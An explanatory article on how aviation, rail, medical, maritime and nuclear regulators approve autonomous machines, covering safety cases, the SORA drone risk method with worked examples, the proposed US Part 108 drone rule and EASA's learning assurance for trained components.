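# How safety regulators in aviation, rail, medicine, shipping and hazardous industries have adapted their rules to autonomous machines

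## What do safety regulators normally ask for, and why does autonomy make it harder to supply?

Safety regulators use laws, codes and guidance to decide whether an aircraft, train, medical device, ship or industrial robot that makes some of its own decisions may enter service. Each of these sectors had a procedure for approving dangerous machinery long before anyone proposed removing the crew or training part of the machine on data, and regulators have mostly adapted that procedure. Its main steps are much the same in every sector, though their names differ.

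### What a regulator asks to see

Safety regulators normally ask for assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory, distinguishes assurance from a guarantee in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021). Assurance gives grounds for thinking that harm is unlikely, and greater assurance costs more money.

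One example is altitude hold, an ordinary autopilot function. The pilot selects a height, and a computer compares it with the height the aircraft's sensors report and moves the control surfaces on the tail until the two agree. A manufacturer seeking approval starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the function could lead to harm and traces how each might happen. Ice may block a sensor, so it keeps reporting the old height while the aircraft sinks. A fault may push the nose down hard. The function may also switch itself off without anyone noticing, which is perhaps the worst case because a sound aircraft then drifts towards the ground.

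Engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards. For example, the computer must compare two independent sensors, and must disconnect and sound a warning when they differ by more than a set amount. A requirement on the aircraft becomes a requirement on the autopilot, then on its computer, then on particular lines of code, and at each step the engineers must show which higher requirement the lower one serves. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out a voluntary method from the University of York in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They assume that a developer already has a layered process of this kind. They also expect a search for common causes, which are single events that defeat several protections together, such as ice blocking an inlet that supplies air to both sensors.

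Regulators also ask for verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what is needed in real use. To verify altitude hold, engineers feed the computer two conflicting heights and time how long the function takes to disconnect. To validate it, they might put airline pilots in a simulator late at night and see whether they hear the warning and take over. The function could disconnect on time and still fail validation because the pilots miss the warning or don't take over.

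How much of this a regulator demands depends on the assurance level, a grade set by how bad a failure would be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, uses five levels. In the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a planning document with no legal force, they correspond to failures classed as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. The level also depends on the setting. Loss of control of an airliner is catastrophic, so a system that could cause it needs the highest level, A. The FAA suggests that level D, the second lowest, may be enough for a system that could cause loss of control of a small drone. Dstl also considers exposure, so a design that thousands of operators will use for years needs more assurance than a handful of machines on a brief job.

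Some evidence concerns the process, such as who reviewed the code and which standard they followed, and some concerns the product, chiefly test results. A safety case uses both to support a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It applies only to that use and setting, so a sound case for altitude hold in cruise does not support using it just above a runway. Dstl also wants negative evidence from people who tried to make the system misbehave, and if they found none, they probably did not look hard enough.

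### How rules are written, and what they approve

A prescriptive rule specifies how to meet a safety goal. It might require two altitude sensors of a stated type, which an inspector could check by opening a panel. A goal-based rule specifies the outcome and lets the applicant choose how to achieve it. It might require that no single sensor failure can make the aircraft deviate from its intended altitude without the crew knowing. Prescriptive rules are easy to enforce, but they tie applicants to the technology the drafters had in mind. Goal-based rules can still apply when that technology is replaced, but the applicant must persuade the regulator that the chosen method achieves the goal, and the regulator needs staff who can judge whether it does.

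This is a large part of why autonomy has not displaced existing law. The FAA's rules for aircraft systems require, in essence, that equipment perform its intended function and introduce no unacceptable hazard. The agency applied these rules when software first entered aircraft, and expects them to work for trained components too. But it concedes that the guidance and industry standards engineers use to show that software and complex hardware comply are not adequate for trained components.

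Regulators also differ in what they approve, which may be a product, an operator or an operation. Product approval covers a design, such as a particular autopilot in a particular type of aircraft, and means that it is safe for anyone who follows the manual. Operator approval covers an organisation, including its training, maintenance and procedures. Operation approval covers a specific activity, such as flying a given drone over a given stretch of country. European drone law covers much more than the machine, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) governs operations, remote pilots and the organisations involved. If a ship depends on a control room ashore, approving the hull and its computers covers only part of what needs approval. Under the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) of the International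 Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, the ship and the remote control centre need separate certificates, and safety management has its own certification.

### Automatic, adaptive, autonomous

An automatic system, such as altitude hold, carries out a response that its designers fixed beforehand. An adaptive system adjusts how it responds, within limits the designers set. An adaptive altitude hold might measure how slowly a heavily loaded aircraft responds and make larger control inputs to compensate. An autonomous system makes and carries out decisions towards a goal without full, direct human control. Given the goal of arriving safely, it might abandon the selected height, go round a storm or divert to another airport, though nobody specified that choice in advance. Dstl distinguishes autonomous systems by this ability to deal with situations that the designers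 did not anticipate, and points out that the same ability makes them both worth having and hard to assure.

Legal definitions classify systems differently. IMO calls equipment "autonomous" if it can, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention. Read literally, that includes a good deal of older automation, so IMO adds that enhanced automation does not by itself bring a ship under the Code; the technology must augment or replace functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. The Code also covers remote operation, so it can apply to a ship that a person steers from an office ashore, even if the ship's systems make no control decisions.

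Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. A program that picks a diversion airport may consist entirely of hand-written rules. A camera system trained to recognise runways may only pass a position to an ordinary automatic function. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, and that behaviour then stays fixed in service, so the developer can examine it. If the developer later uses service data to retrain the component, the new version goes through assurance again.

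A component that keeps learning while in service has no fixed version to examine. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It regards such systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new regulation, such as recurrent certification.

### Three assumptions that autonomy upsets

The ordinary procedure works because engineers can specify behaviour in advance, a competent human is present, and the approved design does not change. Autonomy makes all three conditions harder to meet, and training the machine on data makes some of them harder still.

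Autonomous systems work in surroundings too varied to list, so their specifications tend to contain vague requirements. For example, "keep a safe distance from other traffic" cannot be reduced to one number that is right everywhere. Dstl complains that the link between broad intent and precise, testable requirements becomes much looser, and that the pieces of evidence no longer fit together into a safety case. Training causes a worse problem because it breaks the link between requirements and design. Conventional methods rely on a designer being able to explain every part of a design, but the FAA observes that the designer of a neural network cannot trace its thousands of weights to any higher requirement. The training data partly replace the specification, since a set of labelled pictures in effect instructs the network to treat similar pictures as runways. That instruction is incomplete,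 and the regulator wants to know how the network will extend it to an unfamiliar picture.

Autonomy also makes hazard analysis harder. For altitude hold, an engineer can go through the parts and ask what happens if each one sticks, breaks or gives a false reading. The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable at all. Hawkins and colleagues ask the developer to justify the description of the operating context and the set of hazardous scenarios, including those that arise from the system's own decisions, where a conventional safety case could simply list them. The case must also show that the system stays safe outside the described context. They leave open what "sufficiently safe" means, but note that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from its conventional equivalent, so comparing the two directly may be a poor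 way to judge.

Regulators seldom needed to state the assumption that a competent person would be present, because it was so familiar. IMO now states it in the preamble to its Code, explaining that its earlier instruments were written on the assumption that ships would have at least a minimum crew on board. Altitude hold also depends on someone being present. When its sensors conflict, it disconnects and sounds a warning, which only helps if a pilot is there to respond. The pilot also deals with whatever the hazard analysis missed, and no requirement ever had to specify how.

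When there is no pilot, the designer has to provide a fallback state, a predefined safe condition that the system enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. For a train, this may be as simple as stopping. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a ship that stops in a busy channel may create a new danger. A fallback state also does not replace the pilot's general good sense.

Moving the person to a control room restores some of this protection, but regulators are wary of relying on it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". In September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear safety, workplace safety and civil aviation, discussed autonomous inspection robots at a workshop in Manchester. Abeywickrama, Wheeler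 and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* that these bodies expected proof that operators can intervene when needed, and foresaw problems such as reduced awareness of the situation.

Regulators have not settled who should be responsible when automation changes the operator's role. The FAA holds that responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer as automation takes over the work. The IMO keeps overall responsibility for the ship with the master, even when the master is not on board.

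Lastly, approval covers only the version of a design that was assessed. If the maker of altitude hold changes the code, it must show again that the result is safe, which is manageable because such changes are infrequent. Learned components could be revised constantly, since every month of service yields data for a better version, but each update must be assured, which limits how often updates can be released. Installation may also count as a change. Dstl notes that the computers on board often differ from those used in training and may store numbers less precisely, and it advises running most or all of the tests on the hardware that will go into service.

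The environment can also change after a component has been trained. If an airport replaces its lights, a camera system trained on the old ones may perform worse even though nobody has modified it. EASA therefore suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect such drift after deployment.

### The instruments and their legal force

The sectors have responded with instruments that differ greatly in legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding. In European aviation, an "acceptable means of compliance" is a way of meeting a binding rule that the regulator has agreed in advance to accept, though an applicant may propose another. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) gave that status to version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for judging a proposed drone operation, and left version 2.0 in force alongside it. EASA's draft specifications on trustworthy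 AI, known as NPA 2025-07, are still only a proposal and so bind nobody. The American rule for drones flying beyond their pilot's sight, Part 108, was also still a proposal on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline for a final text, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

British railways rely on an older general law, the Common Safety Method, a 2013 EU regulation on assessing the risk of changes to the railway. It still applies in Great Britain, according to *European railway safety legislation* by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). ORR last issued guidance on it in *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024). ORR promises amended guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing duties apply to digital technology, including AI, in *Impact of ROGS*, a page on its reviews of the main railway safety regulations.

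Shipping has a new code for autonomous ships, which is voluntary for now. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032. In medicine, the United States Congress amended the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022 to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a device together with a plan for later changes to it. Licence conditions for British nuclear sites require safety cases that cover the whole plant, including any robots.

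| Sector | Regulator or rule-making body | Main instrument | Legal status, December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: drones, EU | European Commission, with EASA | Regulation 2019/947, with SORA 2.5 | Binding regulation; SORA is an accepted means of compliance | May 2019; September 2025 |
| Aviation: drones, US | FAA | Part 108 | Proposal (as of 3 December) | August 2025 |
| Aviation: trained components, EU | EASA | NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | November 2025 |
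| Rail, Great Britain | ORR | Common Safety Method, Regulation 402/2013 | Binding | 2013; retained in British law from January 2021 |
| Medical devices, US | FDA | Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding statute; makers choose whether to submit a plan | December 2022 |
| Shipping, international | IMO | MASS Code | Voluntary code | In effect from July 2026 |
| Nuclear sites, Great Britain | Office for Nuclear Regulation | Site licence conditions under the Nuclear Installations Act | Binding | Act of 1965 |

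## How do aviation regulators approve drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight?

A drone that is nearly harmless over a moor can be lethal over a market square. Aviation regulators therefore approve most higher-risk drone flights by assessing where the drone will fly, how high, over whom and under whose control. They examine the aircraft itself only as closely as that operation warrants. In crewed aviation, by contrast, once a regulator has certified an airliner's design, airlines may fly it over both cities and oceans.

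A pilot who can see the drone can steer it away from people and watch for other aircraft, but only at short range. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) puts the limit for a one-metre drone with rotors at 347 metres, beyond which the pilot can no longer tell which way it is pointing. Pipeline inspections and parcel deliveries usually require flying well beyond that, so operators must rely on equipment and procedures to keep the drone away from people and other aircraft.

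European law sorts drone flights into three categories. Low-risk flights within sight belong to the "open" category and need no authorisation. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying people, and is regulated much like crewed aviation. Most flights beyond sight belong to the "specific" category between these two, where the operator assesses the risk and applies to the national aviation authority for authorisation. For some common kinds of flight, the authorities have done the assessment in advance. For the rest, operators usually use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA).

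The original text is the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national regulators that drafts common drone rules for its members to adopt. An employee of the delivery firm Wing and a Swiss regulator co-led the task force that wrote the main text, and its members included staff of DJI and Zipline. The company staff knew the aircraft well, but their employers would have to meet the requirements they helped write.

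### From a tolerable death rate to a grade

SORA starts from safety targets for people not involved in the operation. On the ground, EASA sets the target at fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, the target is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep them apart. JARUS chose these values so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

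No operator can measure such a small death rate directly, so SORA splits it into how often the crew loses control and how many people a crashing drone would hit. The model assumes that a drone up to three metres across endangers 65 square metres of ground when it crashes, and that most impacts kill. Over land with 10 people per square kilometre, an average crash would kill 0.00065 people. If the crew loses control once in 1,000 hours, the rate is 0.65 deaths per million hours, which is within the target. With 100 times as many people below, the crew must not lose control more than once in 100,000 hours.

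The method works in steps of about a factor of ten and is no more precise than that. At 50 people per square kilometre, the upper limit of the same density band, this calculation gives about three deaths per million hours, without counting anyone indoors as protected.

### The same drone over farmland and over a town

For example, an operator might want to inspect power lines with a fixed-wing drone that has a wingspan of 2.5 metres, weighs 15 kilograms, flies at up to 30 metres per second and normally stays below 100 metres. The operator first writes a concept of operations, which describes what the drone will do, where, with whom and under whose control.

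The operator then draws three nested zones. The drone normally flies in the innermost zone. If it strays into the surrounding contingency volume, the crew must bring it back or land it. These two zones together form the operational volume. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the operational volume where the drone should come down if the crew loses control.

EASA's formulas put the top of this drone's contingency volume at about 150 metres. The buffer is about 150 metres wide if the drone cuts its power and sets its control surfaces so that it cannot glide. If it only cuts its power, a drone that glides 20 metres for every metre of height could travel three kilometres, and the buffer must be that wide. The operator must use the highest population density anywhere in the zones, so a drone that glides well may bring a distant village into the calculation.

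A table then gives the ground risk class, from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the population density below. This drone is in class 4 over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and in class 6 over a town with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre.

The operator can lower the class by using mitigations. Each point off represents a cut in risk of roughly 90%. Over the town, the operator can take one point off for shelter, because people spend at most about a tenth of their time outdoors and a drone under 25 kilograms is unlikely to break through an ordinary roof. This reduction is not available over open farmland, which has too few buildings. A parachute that makes a crash 90% less dangerous takes off another point, provided that no single failure can both bring the drone down and impair the parachute.

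SORA also gives the airspace a risk class from a to d, according to how often a drone would meet crewed aircraft there. Class a covers reserved airspace and places where hardly anyone flies, such as parts of northern Sweden. Below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, away from airports, the usual starting class is b over countryside and c over towns. An operator can argue for a lower class by flying only at times or in places with less air traffic.

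The operator must deal with any remaining collision risk during the flight, and the requirements are stricter for higher classes. In class b, avoiding another aircraft may involve little more than descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft are not expected. Class c requires better detection equipment, of a kind already used in aviation.

The ground and air classes together determine SORA's form of assurance level, the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI.

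| | Farmland | Town | Town, with parachute | Town, with parachute and quieter airspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 50 | Under 5,000 | Under 5,000 | Under 5,000 |
| Initial ground risk class | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Points off for mitigations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Final ground risk class | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | c | c | b |
| SAIL | III | IV | IV | III |
| Evidence on the design | Designer's statement | EASA verification | EASA verification | Designer's statement |

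The parachute alone does not lower the SAIL, because air class c requires at least SAIL IV however low the risk to people on the ground. The operator has to reduce both the ground risk and the air risk to get back to SAIL III.

SAIL III corresponds to losing control about once in 1,000 hours, and SAIL IV to about once in 10,000. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone meets the design requirements. For more dangerous operations, the designer must get the drone itself approved, with a design verification report from EASA at SAIL IV and a type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft, at SAIL V and VI.

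### What the operator has to show

The SAIL determines how thoroughly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and bad weather. EASA grades the "robustness" of each as low, medium or high, based on how well a measure reduces risk and how good the proof is. The lower of the two sets the grade, so an excellent maintenance programme supported only by the operator's word rates as low.

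At low robustness, a declaration from the applicant is enough. At medium robustness, the applicant must identify the supporting evidence and usually submit it. At high robustness, the authority or a body it appoints checks the evidence before the flights begin. When the power-line drone moves from SAIL III to SAIL IV, the robustness required for the objective on operator competence rises from medium to high, and the drone's essential components must meet an airworthiness standard that SAIL III does not require.

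Containment requirements address the risk of a drone flying away altogether. The operator assesses the area the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, which extends 5.4 kilometres for the example drone. EASA works through a nearly identical case, at SAIL III over mostly rural and suburban land, and finds that it requires low containment. At that level, the average population density around the operation must stay below 50,000 people per square kilometre, with no gathering of more than 40,000 people within a kilometre.

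Low containment requires that no single failure likely to occur in the drone's lifetime can take it out of the operational volume, and that the flight ends immediately if the drone does leave. Medium containment also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can take it beyond the buffer. One way to achieve this is to add an independent safety monitor, a simpler, separately checked system that can override a less predictable one. Here, the monitor ends the flight when the drone crosses the boundary. It needs only the drone's position, so it can work however complicated the autopilot is, but it cannot prevent a crash inside the boundary.

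A lower SAIL can require stronger containment, because the authority has seen less evidence that the drone will stay under control. It therefore needs more assurance that the drone cannot reach a nearby crowd.

The finished file is a safety case for one operation and contains rather little about how the drone makes decisions. EASA accepts that some highly automated drones may fly without allowing a remote pilot to intervene, in which case the objective on protecting the aircraft from the pilot's errors no longer applies. At SAIL II, the authority would not normally ask for a safety analysis of the design, but the designer should explain any novel or complex features in writing. EASA has separate proposals for learned components.

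SORA also doesn't cover collisions between two drones or damage to critical infrastructure. The second omission is a problem for drones that inspect power lines, and EASA recommends a separate assessment with the infrastructure's owner.

### How Europe and Britain use it

After nearly four years of using the earlier version of SORA, operators and authorities asked for clearer and simpler procedures, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 with a few changes. It removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements, which it judged out of proportion to the risk, and instead recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III. That decision is debatable because these aircraft depend on a radio link.

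SORA 2.0 remains in force as an alternative to version 2.5, but a national authority can limit which versions it accepts. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, has accepted only version 2.5 for new applications since 31 March 2026, while existing authorisations remain valid until they expire (Traficom, *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*).

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has its own adaptation, which is likewise an accepted means of compliance. Under the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, as it stood before an amendment due on 1 October 2026, the applicant must pay for and pass two assessments. The CAA first settles the SAIL, then examines the evidence for the safety objectives and containment, so that operators don't prepare extensive evidence for the wrong level. EASA recommends a similar early agreement but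 does not require it.

The CAA is stricter than EASA about where drones may fly. EASA allows authorities to consider a general authorisation for operators with good procedures for choosing their own sites. For flights beyond sight, the CAA lists the approved volumes of airspace in the authorisation, and the operator may not add others without permission. Operators who want to fly several drones at once must make a further application outside UK SORA, or may have to wait for a policy that the CAA has not yet released. However, a designer can obtain a "SAIL Mark" certificate for a drone, which operators can rely on in their own applications.

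### The American proposal

In the United States, the ordinary rules for small drones require pilots to keep the aircraft in sight, and operators who want to fly beyond that range must ask the FAA for a waiver or exemption. In 2024, Congress told the agency to write a general rule instead. The FAA missed its first deadline and published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. According to Ryan, the final text had been with the White House's regulatory office since 10 July 2026 and was still unpublished in early December. The final rule may differ from the provisions described here.

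The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) flying no higher than 400 feet. As in SORA, requirements are stricter where more people live below the flight, but the rule sets the limits, so the operator does not calculate a risk class for each operation. An operator with a small fleet and lower-risk flights would apply for a permit, and one with larger or riskier operations would apply for a certificate.

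The maker would test the drone against industry standards that the FAA has accepted, then submit a declaration of compliance. The FAA could question the declaration but would issue no type certificate. This resembles how Europe treats SAIL III, except that the declaration would also cover heavier aircraft and busier places. Much of the rule's protection would therefore depend on standards that industry committees write.

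The drones would also have simplified controls. A person could tell the drone to hold, return or land, but would not steer it with a joystick; software would carry out the manoeuvre. The FAA therefore proposes to require no pilot's licence for this work and to create two roles instead. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a flight coordinator would monitor the flights, possibly several at once, and intervene when necessary. This arrangement removes many opportunities for handling errors, but it also prevents a skilled pilot from improvising, so the designers must anticipate more situations in advance.

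### Who gives way

Drones must currently give way to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, according to Ryan, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Crewed aircraft would keep priority when arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

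Pilots' groups, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, object, arguing that drones should detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it carries a transmitter. The short time a pilot has to react supports their argument. A light aircraft at 50 metres per second covers the 347 metres in EASA's visibility figure in seven seconds. The pilot might notice a speck sooner, but only by looking in the right direction while flying low, which is already demanding for pilots of crop sprayers and rescue helicopters.

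The case for the proposal is that pilots can keep priority by carrying a transmitter, and that most crewed aircraft away from airports fly above 400 feet. This addresses the complaint about fairness better than the danger of collision. If a transmitter fails, a drone that relies only on signals will not detect the aircraft, and the pilot may not know that they must now give way. The FAA reopened consultation on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

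Small drone businesses have other worries. The proposal would admit only drones made in the United States or in a country with a suitable airworthiness agreement, and many small firms fly Chinese ones. Some also need to steer by hand close to structures, which the simplified controls would rule out. The lighter permits would reduce these firms' paperwork, and they could still fly within sight under the existing rules, but they could not use ineligible drones for the longer flights they want to sell.

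### What flying experience can show

SORA lets operators use safe flight hours as evidence. A designer can support some of the safety objectives with 30 flight hours without a loss of control at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III. Completing 3,000 such hours gives 95% confidence that the true rate of loss of control is below about one per 1,000 flight hours. In EASA's example, an operator authorised at SAIL II to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre completes 3,000 hours without losing control, and may then fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000.

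The flights must represent the new operation in every respect except the number of people below, and changes to the drone must not undermine the earlier results. Authorities may let operators pool their hours if their aircraft, procedures and training are equivalent. At SAIL IV, the same method would require 30,000 flight hours without a loss of control, and EASA does not consider it feasible at that level or above.

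The death-rate target is even harder to confirm from the record alone, because reaching the same confidence would take about three million flight hours without a death. Deaths rarely go unreported, but they are too infrequent for a regulator to learn much from them about one type of drone. Losses of control are more informative, if operators report them. The CAA is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and test the assumptions behind the targets. In the meantime, it treats an application that follows UK SORA as meeting the targets.

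A single accident can reveal risks that the calculations omit. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Population density does not affect whether a drone can detect a crane, and two drones with the same software may well make the same mistake.

American waivers have let companies gain experience, but each covers particular flights under particular conditions, so a good record under one waiver is weak evidence about flights under another. The FAA is still expanding its trials, and on 27 August 2026 it announced a second phase of BEYOND, its programme for flights beyond the pilot's sight, with up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

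## How does Europe's aviation regulator propose to certify a component that was trained?

EASA proposes to certify trained components through learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Neither SORA nor the older rules for aircraft software help EASA judge a camera system that learned from pictures to recognise a runway. SORA barely covers how a drone makes its decisions, and the older rules assume that people wrote the software's decisions down in advance. The idea of learning assurance came from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. As of December 2026, learning assurance still consists of guidance and draft rules, although EASA has applied early versions to individual certification projects.

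### Why tracing the code is not enough

Makers of aircraft software usually follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, such as holding altitude. They also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If a line never runs, the engineers have missed a test or a requirement, or the line does something no requirement calls for. At the highest assurance level, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

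Code coverage tests reveal very little about a neural network. Its code consists mostly of short loops that multiply numbers by stored weights and add up the results, so processing a single picture runs nearly all of it, and the tests reach full coverage almost at once. But the network's ability to tell a runway from a motorway depends on the weights, which no programmer chose. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes learning assurance as EASA's equivalent of the older method.

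Engineers can still write a requirement for the whole component, such as "mark the corners of the runway to within two pixels", but they cannot break it down any further. Learning assurance is meant to fill the gap between that requirement and the weights with evidence about the data, the training and the network's performance on pictures it has never processed.

### Levels of authority

EASA first classifies a system by how much authority it has over decisions. Its scale runs from 0 to 3, and the upper three levels each have two subdivisions. For a runway camera, the levels might look like this:

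| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded pictures of approaches |
| 1A | Helps a person take in information | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends abandoning the landing |
| 2A | Decides and acts under human oversight, on tasks the person has assigned | Steers the approach while the pilot watches |
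| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, and the two can divide the tasks afresh | Agrees with the pilot on another runway, then flies part of the approach |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Lands the aircraft while someone on the ground can intervene |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands the aircraft alone |

The same trained network could serve at any of these levels, because they describe how much authority a system has, not how it was built. EASA also requires more evidence when a failure could cause more harm, as it does for ordinary systems. A level 1 display that pilots rely on in fog may therefore need more evidence than a level 2 system that steers an empty aircraft slowly towards a hangar.

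The distinction between levels 1 and 2 is less clear in practice than in the definitions. If a pilot accepts every recommendation from a level 1B system, the system is in effect making the decisions. EASA acknowledges that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and it asks whether the role expected of them is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

### A runway camera, step by step

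EASA sets out its method in the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). One of the paper's worked examples is a visual landing guidance system from Daedalean. The system described below is invented but similar. A camera in the nose of a business jet photographs the ground ahead, a neural network finds the four corners of the runway, and ordinary software uses the corners to work out whether the aircraft is on the correct path. Two pilots see the result on a display and fly the aircraft themselves, so this is a level 1 system.

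The manufacturer begins with a concept of operations and then describes the conditions in which the whole system will work, for example daylight approaches to paved runways from five kilometres out. EASA calls these conditions the operational domain, and uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions specified for the trained part. The trained part needs its own description because the network receives only pictures. The manufacturer has to translate "daylight" into a range of sun angles, and "approach" into ranges of distance, height and sideways offset. It must also include conditions that a pilot would not mention, such as raindrops on the lens or an overexposed image.

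The network's domain may need to be wider than the system's. If the aircraft drifts off the approach path, the network must find the runway so that the display can show the error. The manufacturer must also decide how the system handles images outside the network's domain. A network trained only on paved runways will still output four runway corners when the camera points at a ploughed field, unless the system detects that the image is unfamiliar.

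**Requirements for the component and its data.** The safety assessment shows which errors matter most. Failing to find the runway is a nuisance in clear weather, because the pilots can look out of the window, but marking a parallel taxiway as the runway is much worse. The manufacturer therefore sets separate limits for missed runways, false runways and misplaced runway corners.

It also specifies the data, which conventional development would hardly treat as part of the design. Suppose the domain has ten conditions, such as sun angle, visibility and surface colour, and engineers divide each into four ranges. That gives 4 to the power of 10, or just over a million, combinations. No manufacturer will photograph them all, so it must argue which conditions can interact and which it can safely treat separately. Low sun and a wet surface, for example, belong together because they produce glare.

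**Data quality and representativeness.** EASA wants the data to be complete, covering the whole operational design domain, and representative, containing each condition about as often as it will occur in service. These aims can conflict. Low sun over fresh snow may account for one approach in several thousand, so a representative collection would contain too few examples for the network to learn from. The manufacturer can add more such examples to the training data, but it then has to allow for the condition's true frequency when it estimates how often the system will fail.

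Labels need checking too, because the network will learn any consistent mistake in them. If the people marking the pictures place each corner at the edge of the painted stripes when the requirement refers to the edge of the pavement, the finished system will do the same. It will still score well in testing if the test pictures contain the same mistake. EASA therefore expects records that trace the data to their origin, along with quality controls and continued verification.

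The regulator also expects three sets of data to be independent. Engineers use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the network. ("Validation" here doesn't mean checking the system in real use.) They keep the test set aside for the final assessment. If they split the frames of a video at random, nearly identical pictures would land in all three sets, and the network could score well by memorizing particular airports. Keeping some airports out of training altogether gives a more reliable result.

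Engineers record how they trained the network, including its structure, the error measure they minimised and the rule for when to stop, so that someone else can examine and repeat the process. They also have to balance two kinds of error, which statisticians call bias and variance. A network that is too simple misses real patterns, such as how a runway's shape changes with distance, while one that is too flexible may fit incidental details in the training pictures, such as a hangar beside one runway. EASA lists this trade-off among the main challenges for its guidance.

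**Verification of the trained model.** The engineers measure performance on the test set for each range as well as overall, since a good average can hide a bad result for wet runways. They test robustness by adding blur, haze or small disturbances to the pictures and checking that the predicted corners do not shift sharply. They must also show that the network generalises, meaning it performs about as well on new pictures from its operational design domain as on those it learned from.

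Learning theory offers guarantees of generalisation, but the simplest of them shows how little the training data can prove. Suppose training could have produced any of N different networks and used n independent pictures. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new pictures differs from the rate on the training pictures by no more than

√((ln N + ln 40) / 2n).

A modest network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. To keep the difference between its error rates on training pictures and on new ones below one percentage point, the manufacturer would need about 111 billion training pictures. More refined bounds require fewer pictures but are often still too loose to be useful for large networks.

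With a separate test set, N is 1 because the engineers fix the network before they open that set, and about 18,400 pictures are enough for the same precision of one percentage point. This smaller number depends on the data sets being independent of each other. The guarantee also assumes that the test pictures are independent samples of the conditions the aircraft will meet, and thirty frames from one second of video provide little more information than a single frame. Even when these assumptions hold, one percentage point is very coarse by aviation standards, and tests alone cannot easily demonstrate the low failure rates that the most critical functions need.

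EASA sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for practical ways to assess how well models generalise, whether data are complete and representative, and how robust algorithms and models are. EASA describes these topics as central to making AI assurance practicable, and in Issue 02 it planned to use the project's results to fill in its anticipated means of compliance. A requirement for "representative" data has little effect until an applicant and an inspector agree on how to measure representativeness.

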